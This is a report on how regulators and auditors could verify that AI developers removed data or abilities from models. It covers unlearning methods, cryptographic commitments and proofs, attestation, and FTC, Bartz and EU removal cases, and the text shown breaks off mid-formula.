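# Verifying that an AI developer has removed data or capabilities: commitments, proofs of training and their limits

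## Removing data or abilities from a model, and the cryptographic tools for checking it

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of particular training data from a trained AI model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to work on simple classifiers more than two decades ago, and dates the policy interest to about 2016, when experts began to propose unlearning as a way to honour the European "right to be forgotten". The term has broadened with generative models. Rights holders now want their works removed from models, and safety researchers want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

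Someone who asks a developer to remove data or abilities from a model can rarely check that it was done. The developer holds the model and the training data, and usually shows neither. It also has reasons to do less than it was asked. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) points out that updating a model takes computing power and that the model may perform worse afterwards. The verifier is the party checking the removal, perhaps a regulator, a court-appointed monitor, an auditor or the person whose data are at stake. The forget set is the records that must be removed, and the retain set is the training records that stay.

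### How records become weights

A neural network is a fixed formula containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, the weights. To set them, the developer starts from random values, feeds in a record or a small batch of records, and measures how far off the network's prediction is (the loss). It then works out in which direction each weight would have to move to reduce the loss, a calculation whose result is the gradient, and moves every weight a little that way. The learning rate η fixes the size of the move:

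new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The developer repeats this for all the records, often in several passes. Eisenhofer and colleagues write the finished model as the sum of the starting weights and the updates from every record in every pass.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which starts at 0 and is also the model's output. The training data are record A, with the value 2, and record B, with the value 4, and each training step moves *w* halfway towards the value of one record. The step on A takes *w* from 0 to 1, and the step on B takes it from 1 to 2.5. Deleting the file that contains A after training leaves *w* at 2.5, because the model does not use the file when it runs.

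Training on B alone would have taken *w* from 0 to 2. Subtracting A's update of 1 from the final weight takes less computation than retraining, but it gives 1.5 because B's update depended on the weight's value after training on A. In a real network, every update after a record's first use may carry some trace of that record, spread over weights that nobody can read directly. This is why Bogen and colleagues warn that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database.

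Inspecting the finished weights also cannot establish which data produced them. A single record with the value 5 would also have taken *w* from 0 to 2.5, so a developer that trained on A and B could hand over that number and claim never to have used either. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that in real models, too, other entries in a dataset can closely mimic one record's contribution, so a developer can attribute the same weights to several different datasets. They conclude that a verifier should ask for evidence about the procedure that produced the weights, and much of the cryptographic work on unlearning starts from that conclusion.

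### Unlearning, filtering and suppression

*Exact unlearning* means retraining all or part of the model so that the forget set is never used to compute the new one. In the toy case it gives 2. Real training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the records, so two honest runs can produce different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore define unlearning as exact when the procedure produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining on the retain set would.

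The best-known way to reduce the retraining needed to remove data is SISA, a 2021 scheme that *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) places among the first techniques in the field. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. With twenty equal shards, one deletion request means redoing about a twentieth of the training, or less if the developer has kept intermediate checkpoints. If requests are scattered over all twenty shards, the developer has to redo most of the training. SISA must also be adopted before training, so it can't be used on models already trained without it, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls its overhead prohibitive for large language models.

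*Approximate unlearning* changes an existing model so that it resembles one trained without the forget set. Subtracting A's update, which gave 1.5 where retraining gave 2, is a small example of amnesiac unlearning. In another method, the developer takes training steps that increase the loss on the forget set, the reverse of ordinary training. Either method counts as unlearning if the resulting model matches a retrained one to within a stated tolerance. Several measures of the difference are reasonable, so the claim itself has to specify how the tolerance is measured. Some approximate methods come with a mathematical bound on the difference, but Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all of these were designed for classifiers and do not transfer easily to generative models.

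*Filtering* removes documents from the data before training. *DETER* (2026) removed medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models on the rest. For the documents the filter catches, the effect is the same as exact unlearning, since the model never trains on them. The filter can miss documents, though. A person's deletion request can name particular records, but to filter out a topic such as "medicine" or "bioweapons", somebody has to decide which documents belong to it.

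Even perfect removal of the records guarantees less than people tend to expect. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model trained without any record of it may still produce because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Testing whether a model generates the number after a deletion therefore can't prove whether the developer told the truth about deleting it.

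*Suppression* stops a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass some queries to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), these include certain requests about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic accurately calls these measures safeguards, but a verifier who had access only to Fable 5 and did not know about the rerouting could easily conclude that it lacks the abilities Mythos 5 displays.

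Suppression can also involve changing the weights. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the network's internal signals on a chosen subject towards a random direction while trying to leave other subjects alone. Despite its name, the method does not involve comparing the result with a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified forget set, and to call the rest suppression, editing, refusal training or output filtering. The distinction matters to a verifier because a developer can score very well on a test that counts correct answers about the forget set by training its model to answer "I don't know". That training may leave the model further from the retrained model than when it started, because the retrained model would often have made a sensible guess.

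*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction and adds the case of search indexes, caches and stored memories, which modern products attach to the model. Data can remain in the weights after its source document is deleted, or in a cache after it is removed from the weights, so each removal needs its own evidence.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

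The obvious way for a verifier to check a procedure is to repeat it, but for a large model that would mean owning a data centre and receiving all of the developer's data. Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. Someone with a laptop rents powerful machines to run a calculation and wants to know that the answer is right without redoing the calculation. Parno's *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* calls this setting *verifiable computation*. A weak client outsources a function to one or more workers, and checking the result must take substantially less effort than computing it.

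*Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) compares ways for a client to check a computation run on someone else's machine. The client can have several machines do the same work, which fails if they all share a fault. It can recheck a small sample, which works only if errors are fairly common. It can rely on trusted hardware, which requires trusting whoever built it. Or it can ask for a proof of correctness that takes little computation to check. Sampling, trusted hardware and proofs all have counterparts in methods for checking AI developers, and these weaknesses carry over.

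That a cheap check can exist at all is surprising, and the simplest case is a matter of school arithmetic. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a server claims that the product of

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

is C = [19 22; 43 51], where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry should be 50. The client picks random multipliers for the rows, say 1 and 2, and combines the rows of A accordingly: once the first plus twice the second gives (7, 10). Multiplying this by B gives (105, 122). The same combination of the rows of C gives (105, 124). The mismatch exposes the error, and the client never computed A times B.

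This is Freivalds' algorithm, from 1977. For tables with *n* rows and columns, the check takes on the order of *n*² steps, compared with *n*³ for ordinary multiplication. At *n* = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes only if the random multipliers happen to cancel the error. *Maverick* (2026) puts the probability of this at no more than 1 divided by the size of the number system used, which the designer can make very large. The multipliers must be kept from the server in advance, because it could otherwise arrange its errors to cancel.

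General-purpose proof systems extend the trick from one multiplication to a whole program. As Walfish and Blumberg describe it, the client and server first translate the program into a circuit, a network of elementary operations. The server runs the circuit to obtain a transcript listing the value on every wire. If the claimed output is wrong, no valid transcript exists. Reading the whole transcript would take the client as much work as running the program, so the server encodes it in a longer, redundant form in which any mistake shows up almost everywhere. The client then inspects a few random places. The client can force the server to fix its encoding before revealing which places it will inspect, or hide its questions by encrypting them.

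The AI developer is in the position of the powerful, untrusted server, with two complications. First, it wants to keep its weights and data secret, but Freivalds' check requires the client to have the matrices. Second, the developer supplies the input, which is the training data, while the renter in the cloud story supplies her own input and knows what it is. Even a flawless proof that a model was honestly trained on some dataset is worth little if the developer can choose the dataset afterwards. Walfish and Blumberg do allow the client to hold only a fingerprint of the input, and the cryptographic tools start from that fingerprint.

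### The cryptographic tools

A **hash function** turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, typically 32 bytes. A good one is collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of a ten-terabyte training file in January, then presents a file in June that differs by one comma, the hashes will not match.

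However, a hash does not reliably keep its input secret. Someone who suspects that a hash belongs to a ten-digit phone number can hash all ten billion candidates to find the match. A **commitment** prevents this by mixing in a secret random value before publication. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions of its two properties. *Hiding* means that the published value reveals nothing about the contents. *Binding* means that the developer cannot later open the commitment to different contents. In the paper's example, an insurance company commits to the model that decides its claims, and an auditor approves that model. Customers can then demand evidence that the approved model, rather than a replacement, decided their claim.

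A commitment fixes its contents but doesn't prove that they are accurate or complete. A developer could leave out half its training data and still make a valid commitment to the rest.

A **Merkle tree** lets a developer commit to a long list of records and later prove that a particular record is in it. The developer hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, the root, which it publishes. To show that a record is in the list, it supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For a list of about a million records (2²⁰), the path has twenty 32-byte hashes, or 640 bytes in total. A novelist could use such a path to confirm that her book was in the committed training set without seeing any other book. Proving that the book is absent requires additional techniques, as does removing records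 efficiently, which cryptographers can do with a related tool called a set hash.

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets the developer convince the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, a developer could prove that the model behind its published commitment gives a certain answer to a certain question, while revealing nothing else about the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a commitment alone does not let an auditor run Freivalds' check on secret weights. A zero-knowledge proof also solves this problem.

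Cryptographers want such a proof to have several properties besides secrecy. *Completeness* means that an honest developer with a true statement always convinces the verifier. *Soundness* means that a dishonest developer with a false statement fails, except with negligible probability. *Knowledge soundness* is stricter. For the statement "there exists a dataset with this hash", it requires the developer to actually possess such a dataset. Soundness alone is too weak here because a hash function maps infinitely many possible files to 32-byte values, so almost any value is the hash of some file, even one that the developer made up. Formally, knowledge soundness requires a procedure that could extract the dataset from any prover able to pass the check. Eisenhofer and colleagues base their definition of verifiable unlearning on a requirement of this sort.

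A **succinct proof** is short and quick to check compared with the computation it covers. The common type is the SNARK, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Non-interactive" means that the developer can send the proof without an exchange of questions. A developer could attach a SNARK to the result of a long calculation on a cluster of machines, and a regulator could check it on an ordinary computer without running the calculation. Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, explains that SNARKs are called "arguments" because "proofs" of false statements may exist in these systems, but finding one would take exorbitant computing power.

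Succinctness and secrecy are separate properties. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) complain that people in the blockchain industry routinely call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely short. A verifier needs to know which property a product offers, and a developer with secret weights needs both. Succinct proofs save work only for the verifier. The developer must do the original computation and then much more to build the proof. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which proving one run of a network with about 18 million weights took on the order of a minute on a high-end server. Frontier models are far larger, and training one takes vastly more computation than running it once.

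**Attestation** takes much less computation and relies on a different kind of trust. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that shields a program from other software on the machine. The chip can sign a statement tying an output to the exact code that produced it, and others can check the signature remotely. A developer could run an agreed test on its secret model inside this area and send the verifier the score with the chip's signature over the test code. Allen and colleagues report that running a model this way adds less than 7 percent overhead for a language model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

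Attestation, however, requires the verifier to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. Designers built the chip's protections against hostile software, but Allen and colleagues describe an attack called TEE.Fail that taps the wires between processor and memory. In ordinary cloud computing, the customer relies on the cloud company to keep such attackers out of the building. An AI developer that runs its own data centre already has physical access, so attestation is weaker evidence in its case than cloud companies' marketing would suggest.

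### What the verifier can see

How many of these tools a verifier needs depends on what the developer is willing to show. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into black-box (send inputs and read outputs), grey-box (also see some internal values) and white-box (see everything inside the model). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and company documents. This access is independent of the other levels, because a verifier might see the data but not the weights, or the reverse. For questions of removal, it is useful to distinguish five situations.

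| Access | What the verifier can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Ask about the forget set and read the answers | Cannot tell missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge |
| Output probabilities | Measure how likely the model finds a given text, without waiting for it to appear | Developers hesitate, since these values can give away details of the model's design |
| Two model versions | Put the same questions to the model before and after the removal | Needs assurance that both are the versions the developer says they are |
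| Full weights | Read internal signals, compute gradients, train the model further to see what comes back | Greatest risk of theft, so developers seldom allow it |
| Training data | Search for the forget set and for copies of it | Needs assurance that the data shown are the data used |

A verifier can combine these levels. With both versions of the model and their output probabilities, it can check whether the new version assigns a deleted record a lower probability than the old one did, a much finer measurement than reading chat replies. Some developers also let outsiders train a model further through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues count this as grey-box access, and it gives the verifier one of the main benefits of holding the weights.

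Current practice falls near the top of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access as often limited to querying the model through an interface, at the developer's discretion. Time is also short. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware as possible ways to allow deeper checks without handing over weights or data, but add that these tools must probably become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

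## What developers certify today and what the certificates rest on

A company that claims to have removed data from a model usually supports the claim with its own signed statement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to delete models. In one case, the public can read the documents, from the order to the company's certificate.

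### The Everalbum case

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and according to the FTC it used customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software. Everalbum accepted the terms in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, and the Commission issued the final order on 7 May 2021. The company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts, and 90 days to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face) of everyone who had not agreed to them. It also had to destroy, within the same 90 days, any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. The company had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, for each deletion.

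Destroying whole models avoids the hardest question in unlearning, which is whether one person's photos still influence the weights. A verifier would still want to know whether Everalbum had identified every model trained on the photos, whether any copies survived, and whether the product now on sale was a new model. The order didn't require an inventory before deletion or an outside test, so the FTC relied on the company's word for all three.

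The FTC kept the power to follow up. Everalbum had to keep records to demonstrate its compliance, hand them over within ten days of a request, and let officials interview any staff who agreed. Officials could also pose as customers. These powers are useful once the FTC suspects a problem, but they produce no evidence until it uses them.

The order also let Everalbum keep material that another law or a court order required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. Everalbum had to describe what it was keeping and why, then swear to the deletion within 30 days of the preservation duty ending. A monitor reading this kind of certificate should ask for that description first, because the company may still lawfully hold a copy.

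Everalbum changed its name to Paravision in September 2021. On 5 May 2022 its chief executive, Doug Aley, signed the compliance report due after one year, again under penalty of perjury. In the report's only sentence on deletion, Paravision wrote that it had "timely submitted written statements" confirming the deletions. The report doesn't give the number of photos or models deleted, the dates or the method, and it mentions no outside check. Its only exhibit is about thirty signed forms in which employees acknowledge receiving the order.

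Even this much is public because the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, asked for it. The group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* quotes a May 2021 letter in which the FTC promised to publish the report, with confidential business details removed, rather than leave people to file freedom-of-information requests.

In the same report, Paravision wrote that it had trained none of the technology it sells on data from the Ever app, a claim that matters more to a verifier than the sentence about deletion. It said its images came from public datasets, from employees who had consented in writing, and from suppliers abroad whose contracts oblige them to obtain consent. An outsider testing this would want the Ever photos, or the old models for comparison, but the company had sworn that it had deleted what the order covered. Former users could still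 offer their own pictures, but there is no independent list of which pictures went into which model. If the FTC had made Everalbum commit to its photos and models before destroying them, a later investigator would at least have had a fixed record to compare against.

### Later orders, and a turn away from deletion

The FTC used almost the same clause in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-management app for children. The clause, quoted by the law firm Wiley in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), gave the companies 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms built with the children's data and required them to swear that they had done so. A federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC.

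The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, covered data that had spread beyond the company. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition to pick out suspected shoplifters, and two contractors helped it build the database of faces. The FTC said that Rite Aid would have to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. According to HIPAA Journal, the company had 45 days to delete its own photos and videos, and 60 days to identify everyone who had received them and tell them to delete their copies. A duty to tell third parties to delete data is much weaker than a duty to obtain evidence that they did.

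This settlement did bring in outside assessors, but they examine Rite Aid's information security programme. The FTC relies on an annual certification from the chief executive that the company is complying with the order. There is some reason to want more than that, because the FTC alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid had violated a 2010 data security order and had carried out many checks of its service providers orally, without documenting them.

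The FTC has also used the remedy against companies that sell location data. Its early 2025 orders, summarised in Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data*, require them to delete their historic location records and any data products developed from them. Days before the FTC finalised its order against one of these companies, Gravy Analytics, news outlets reported that it had suffered a data breach. If the thieves took location records, Gravy Analytics can truthfully swear that it has deleted its own copies even though the thieves still have theirs.

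The latest case involving a trained model concerns user photos from the dating site OkCupid. In 2014 OkCupid gave the photos and demographic data to Clarifai, a company developing face recognition, contrary to OkCupid's privacy policy. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 30 March, forbids OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal information. It requires sworn compliance reports and lets the Commission take depositions, but it does not require anyone to delete anything, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

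Clarifai said that it had deleted the material anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 7 April the company certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, which included 3 million photos. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. Nearly twelve years had passed, so a verifier would want to know both, as well as what later products Clarifai had built from those models.

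The FTC may be losing interest in this remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as "viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule out any option. They add that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion. In Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, former federal officials complain that the Commission's May 2026 order against the data broker Kochava does not explicitly forbid keeping personal data indefinitely, as its 2024 order against X-Mode Social did. The Commission still orders companies to delete stored records. According to Mealey's' *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026), it ordered a company to delete unnecessary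 data after a breach that exposed more than 10 million students.

### What Anthropic must destroy under the Bartz settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a class action by authors over books that Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) limits the class to owners of books on an agreed list of nearly half a million titles.

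The duty to destroy covers files. The publishers' association AAP says it includes the original files from the two sites and any copies that originate from them. The Authors Guild describes it as destroying "the pirated files", and *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from the authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, describes it in the same terms. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic must destroy the files within 30 days of final judgment and certify in writing that it has done so.

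The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also removes class members' most obvious legal route to having a model deleted. They release all claims over Anthropic's use of the listed books up to 25 August 2025, including to train AI models. The release covers injunctions as well as damages, so they can't seek a court order to delete a model because of that training. They keep any claims based on what the models produce, and Anthropic gets no licence for future training.

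For a verifier, another assurance in the settlement matters more than the destruction of the files. According to Lieff Cabraser, Anthropic certifies that it did not use material from LibGen or PiLiMi in any commercial model. If that is true, the models it sells contain nothing from the pirated files that would need removing. But the certification does not cover models trained only for research, and nothing in the lawyers' summary indicates that an outsider examined the training data.

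Questioning the models would not verify the certificate either. The release in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* covers scanning as well as downloading, and *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* notes that Anthropic need not destroy scanned copies. A model could therefore have learned a novel from a scan of the printed book. If it recited a chapter, that would show that it had learned the text, but not which file the text came from. The certificate is about the file, which only records of the training data could identify.

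### Erasure in Europe

In the European Union, people can demand that a company erase their personal data, and regulators have had to decide what this means for a trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer that says its model is anonymous must show that there is an insignificant chance of someone extracting the personal data of people in the training set, or obtaining it through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used.

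The Board expects regulators to decide case by case from the developer's documentation. Helpful evidence includes the results of tests in which someone tries to make the model repeat its training data, or to infer whether a particular person's record was in that data. If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase the offending part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate.

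This standard demands more evidence than an oath, because the developer has to produce measurements, but it concerns anonymity rather than removal. The record might still influence a model's behaviour even if every attempt to extract it fails, so a developer could pass the Board's test for anonymity without having removed anything. The developer also usually runs the tests and writes the documents that the regulator reads.

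Enforcement so far has dealt more with procedures and outputs than with weights. In March 2025, 32 European authorities began a joint review of how organisations respond to erasure requests. That month, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had invented a murder conviction for a Norwegian man. By then, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer repeated the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model, and the man had no way to check.

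### Hazardous knowledge

Developers present the evidence for their claims about dangerous knowledge in system cards or model cards, which describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. They make most of these claims without a regulator's order and do not swear to them.

Some developers report filtering their training data. In its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025, OpenAI states that it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, and that it reused filters built for its earlier model GPT-4o. An outsider can't tell from the card how many documents the filters caught or missed. OpenAI also tested the result by training the model further for misuse to see how capable it could become. This test is better evidence than a description of the filter, because anyone who has the weights can repeat it. In August 2025,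 Anthropic also described experiments with filtering out information about weapons, but presented them as research rather than as a property of a model on sale.

For their most capable models, developers have relied on safeguards. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the main barrier against help with biological weapons was a set of classifiers, separate programs that monitor the conversation and block dangerous answers. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a similar combination of trained refusals, automated monitors and account bans. Neither company presented these measures as unlearning, and their use suggests that the models could still answer dangerous questions without them.

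Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By that description, the safeguards restrict access, so a monitor who must check that a developer has removed an ability should ask for different evidence.

### Why disclosure rules do not fill the gap

If the law required developers to disclose their training data, a regulator could in principle compare the disclosures from before and after a removal. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act both require summaries of training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such rules fall short because they require the wrong information, lack enforcement, and may produce information that changes nothing.

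The first problem is that the disclosures lack detail. Under AB 2013, a developer posts a general description of its datasets, including whether they contain personal information or copyrighted works. A novelist can learn from this that the developer used some copyrighted books, but not whether it used hers. To find out, she would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which would let her submit a text and get a yes or no answer about whether it was in the training data. They find that no current policy mandates this access for people who want to know whether a developer used their personal information. Even if she had it, she would have to trust whoever answered, since checking the answer requires the training data.

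If a developer did open its dataset, the auditor would need to know whether the developer trained on that data and whether it also trained on anything else. Shen and colleagues point to methods for the first question, such as comparing the probabilities the model assigns to these texts and to texts left out of training. The second is very difficult to answer unless the auditor already knows what to look for. A removal claim depends mostly on the second question, because a developer can show an auditor a clean dataset and train on a different one.

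A US court has allowed data owners suing OpenAI to inspect its training data, and an inspector in that position might search only for exact strings of words. Shen and colleagues warn that this would miss misspelt, paraphrased and translated copies. They also cite an experiment in which language models reproduced passages by piecing them together from fragments, although the training data contained none of the passages' original word sequences. A developer could therefore alter a text enough to pass the search and train on the altered version.

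Enforcement is weak too. Shen and colleagues draw on the history of American food labels, which had inspired the idea of "nutrition facts" for datasets. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Enforcement was this weak even though any laboratory can test a food label by buying the product, which is far easier than testing a claim about a secret dataset.

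AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and does not provide for audits. Enforcement would probably come under California's unfair competition law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Breaking the AI Act's transparency rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Honest disclosure may also give evidence to people who want to sue the developer for copyright or privacy violations, so Shen and colleagues think some developers will rationally prefer to risk a small penalty. The FTC's sworn statements are better designed in this respect because a person who knowingly signs a false one risks prosecution for perjury, though that threat only works if someone can find out that the statement was false.

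The third problem, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap, is that accurate disclosures help consumers little if all the good models were trained on much the same web pages. This matters less to a regulator or court-appointed monitor, who can order changes without waiting for customers to leave. But Shen and colleagues also advise lawmakers not to require a statement that nobody can verify without creating a way to verify it, and that advice applies directly to removal orders.

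Cryptography might supply those means. As a direction for research, Shen and colleagues propose that developers commit to a dataset before training and later prove that every training step used only data consistent with the commitment. They note that hashes match only exact copies, so a cryptographic check for a deleted article would miss a lightly edited version of it.

None of the removal claims in this section came with a published cryptographic commitment or proof. They rest on the following evidence.

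| Claim | Document | Who vouches | What was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum deleted photos, face embeddings and models | Sworn statements, mentioned in Paravision's 2022 report | The company; its chief executive signed the report | No test described; the FTC could demand records and interviews |
| WW destroyed models built with children's data | Sworn statement required by the 2022 order | The company | The deletion clause asks for no test |
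| Rite Aid deleted images and algorithms, and told third parties to do so | Annual certification to the FTC | Chief executive | Outside assessors cover the security programme |
| Clarifai deleted 3 million OkCupid photos | Certificate to the FTC, April 2026 | The company | No check reported |
| Clarifai deleted the models trained on them | Statement to a congresswoman's office, April 2026 | The company | No check reported; number of models undisclosed |
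| Anthropic destroys the pirated book files | Written certification, due within 30 days of final judgment | The company | No inspection described |
| Anthropic used none of those files in commercial models | *Bartz* settlement agreement | The company | No inspection described |
| A model is anonymous under EU law | Developer's documentation, following Opinion 28/2024 | The developer | A regulator can review the documents and test results |
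| OpenAI filtered biosecurity hazards from gpt-oss's training data | Model card, August 2025 | The company | OpenAI tried training the model for misuse; no outside check of the filters reported |
| Claude Fable 5.2 restricts help with cybersecurity and biology | Release announcement, November 2026 | The company | Not a removal claim: Mythos 5.2 is the same model |

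## Deciding exactly what the developer must prove

Suppose that a developer trained a language model on 10 million documents, in 100,000 update steps of 100 documents each, using every document once. It must now remove 200 of them, which might be a newspaper's articles, a patient's records or a set of laboratory protocols. When it reports that it has done so, it could be making any of five claims:

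1. None of the 200 documents is in the training set that it has declared.
2. It ran an agreed removal procedure, such as retraining on the other 9,999,800 documents.
3. The model behaves as if the developer had never trained it on the 200 documents.
4. The model lacks a particular dangerous ability, and restoring that ability would be costly.
5. No copy of the earlier model survives.

People often treat these as the same claim, but none of the first four implies the next.

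A developer can delete 200 files from its declared training set in an afternoon and keep selling the old model without running any removal procedure. It has a strong incentive to do so, because exact removal takes a lot of compute even for so few documents. The 200 documents are 0.002 percent of the data and directly affected at most 200 steps. But if the developer shuffled the data, the first of them appeared around step 500 on average, and every later step built on weights that it had changed. Even with a checkpoint from just before that point, the developer would have to repeat about 99.5 percent of the training.

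Running a procedure correctly does not guarantee the right behaviour either. A developer could prove that it performed amnesiac unlearning correctly, and the model would still reflect the forget set's influence on later updates, as in the one-weight example. Full retraining avoids this problem for the listed files, though the retain set may still contain copies of them.

Now suppose the 200 documents are protocols for growing a dangerous virus. If the model can work out the same steps from the textbooks in the retain set, retraining without the protocols may leave it about as dangerous as before. An unlearned model that matches the retrained one perfectly will then be dangerous too. Bogen and colleagues add that a user can put the missing information into the prompt, and the model can then use it as if it had never been removed.

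Finally, a developer could remove the ability from its new model but keep the old weights on a backup drive. It might well want to keep them if the new model performs worse.

The verifier should settle which claims it needs proved before it looks at evidence. The FTC's order to Everalbum required the destruction of whole models, so surviving copies mattered a great deal. A safety regulator would care about copies and about what the new model can do. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, warns that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, which lets a developer present only the results that suit it.

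### Why the weights cannot settle the question

A verifier with access to the weights cannot tell from them whether the developer used the 200 documents, because different data can lead to the same weights, as in the one-weight example. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) extends this point to the usual way of training neural networks.

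They compare training to building a castle from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends have lent identical bricks and one asks for his back. If the other friend's brick is still unused, the builder can hand that over and leave the castle alone. A dishonest builder could also paint a brick in the castle to look like someone else's, then claim never to have used the original. A developer could do the equivalent in training by finding other records that would have produced nearly the same update and claiming to have used those. For the 200 documents, the developer would need substitutes for at most 200 steps and could report the other 99,800 truthfully.

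This undermines any definition of unlearning based only on the final weights. Xue and colleagues give the usual definition of exact unlearning, which compares probabilities, but treat it as equivalent to a much weaker condition, that retraining could produce the model. An unchanged model could satisfy the weaker condition if training on the retain set could reach its weights, however unlikely that was.

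Researchers disagree about how easily a developer could find suitable substitutes. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that records giving nearly the same update are vanishingly rare among all possible records. Their proof covers some simple models and, under further assumptions, more general ones. A forger would probably have to use strange-looking data, which statistical tests on the claimed training batches could detect. But a verifier can run those tests only if it has the batches, so this defence also depends on evidence about the training process.

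### Certified removal

Some approximate procedures come with a mathematical guarantee about the result. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define one that compares the models that removal and retraining could produce. For any set T of possible models, the guarantee requires that

P(removal produces a model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining produces a model in T) + δ

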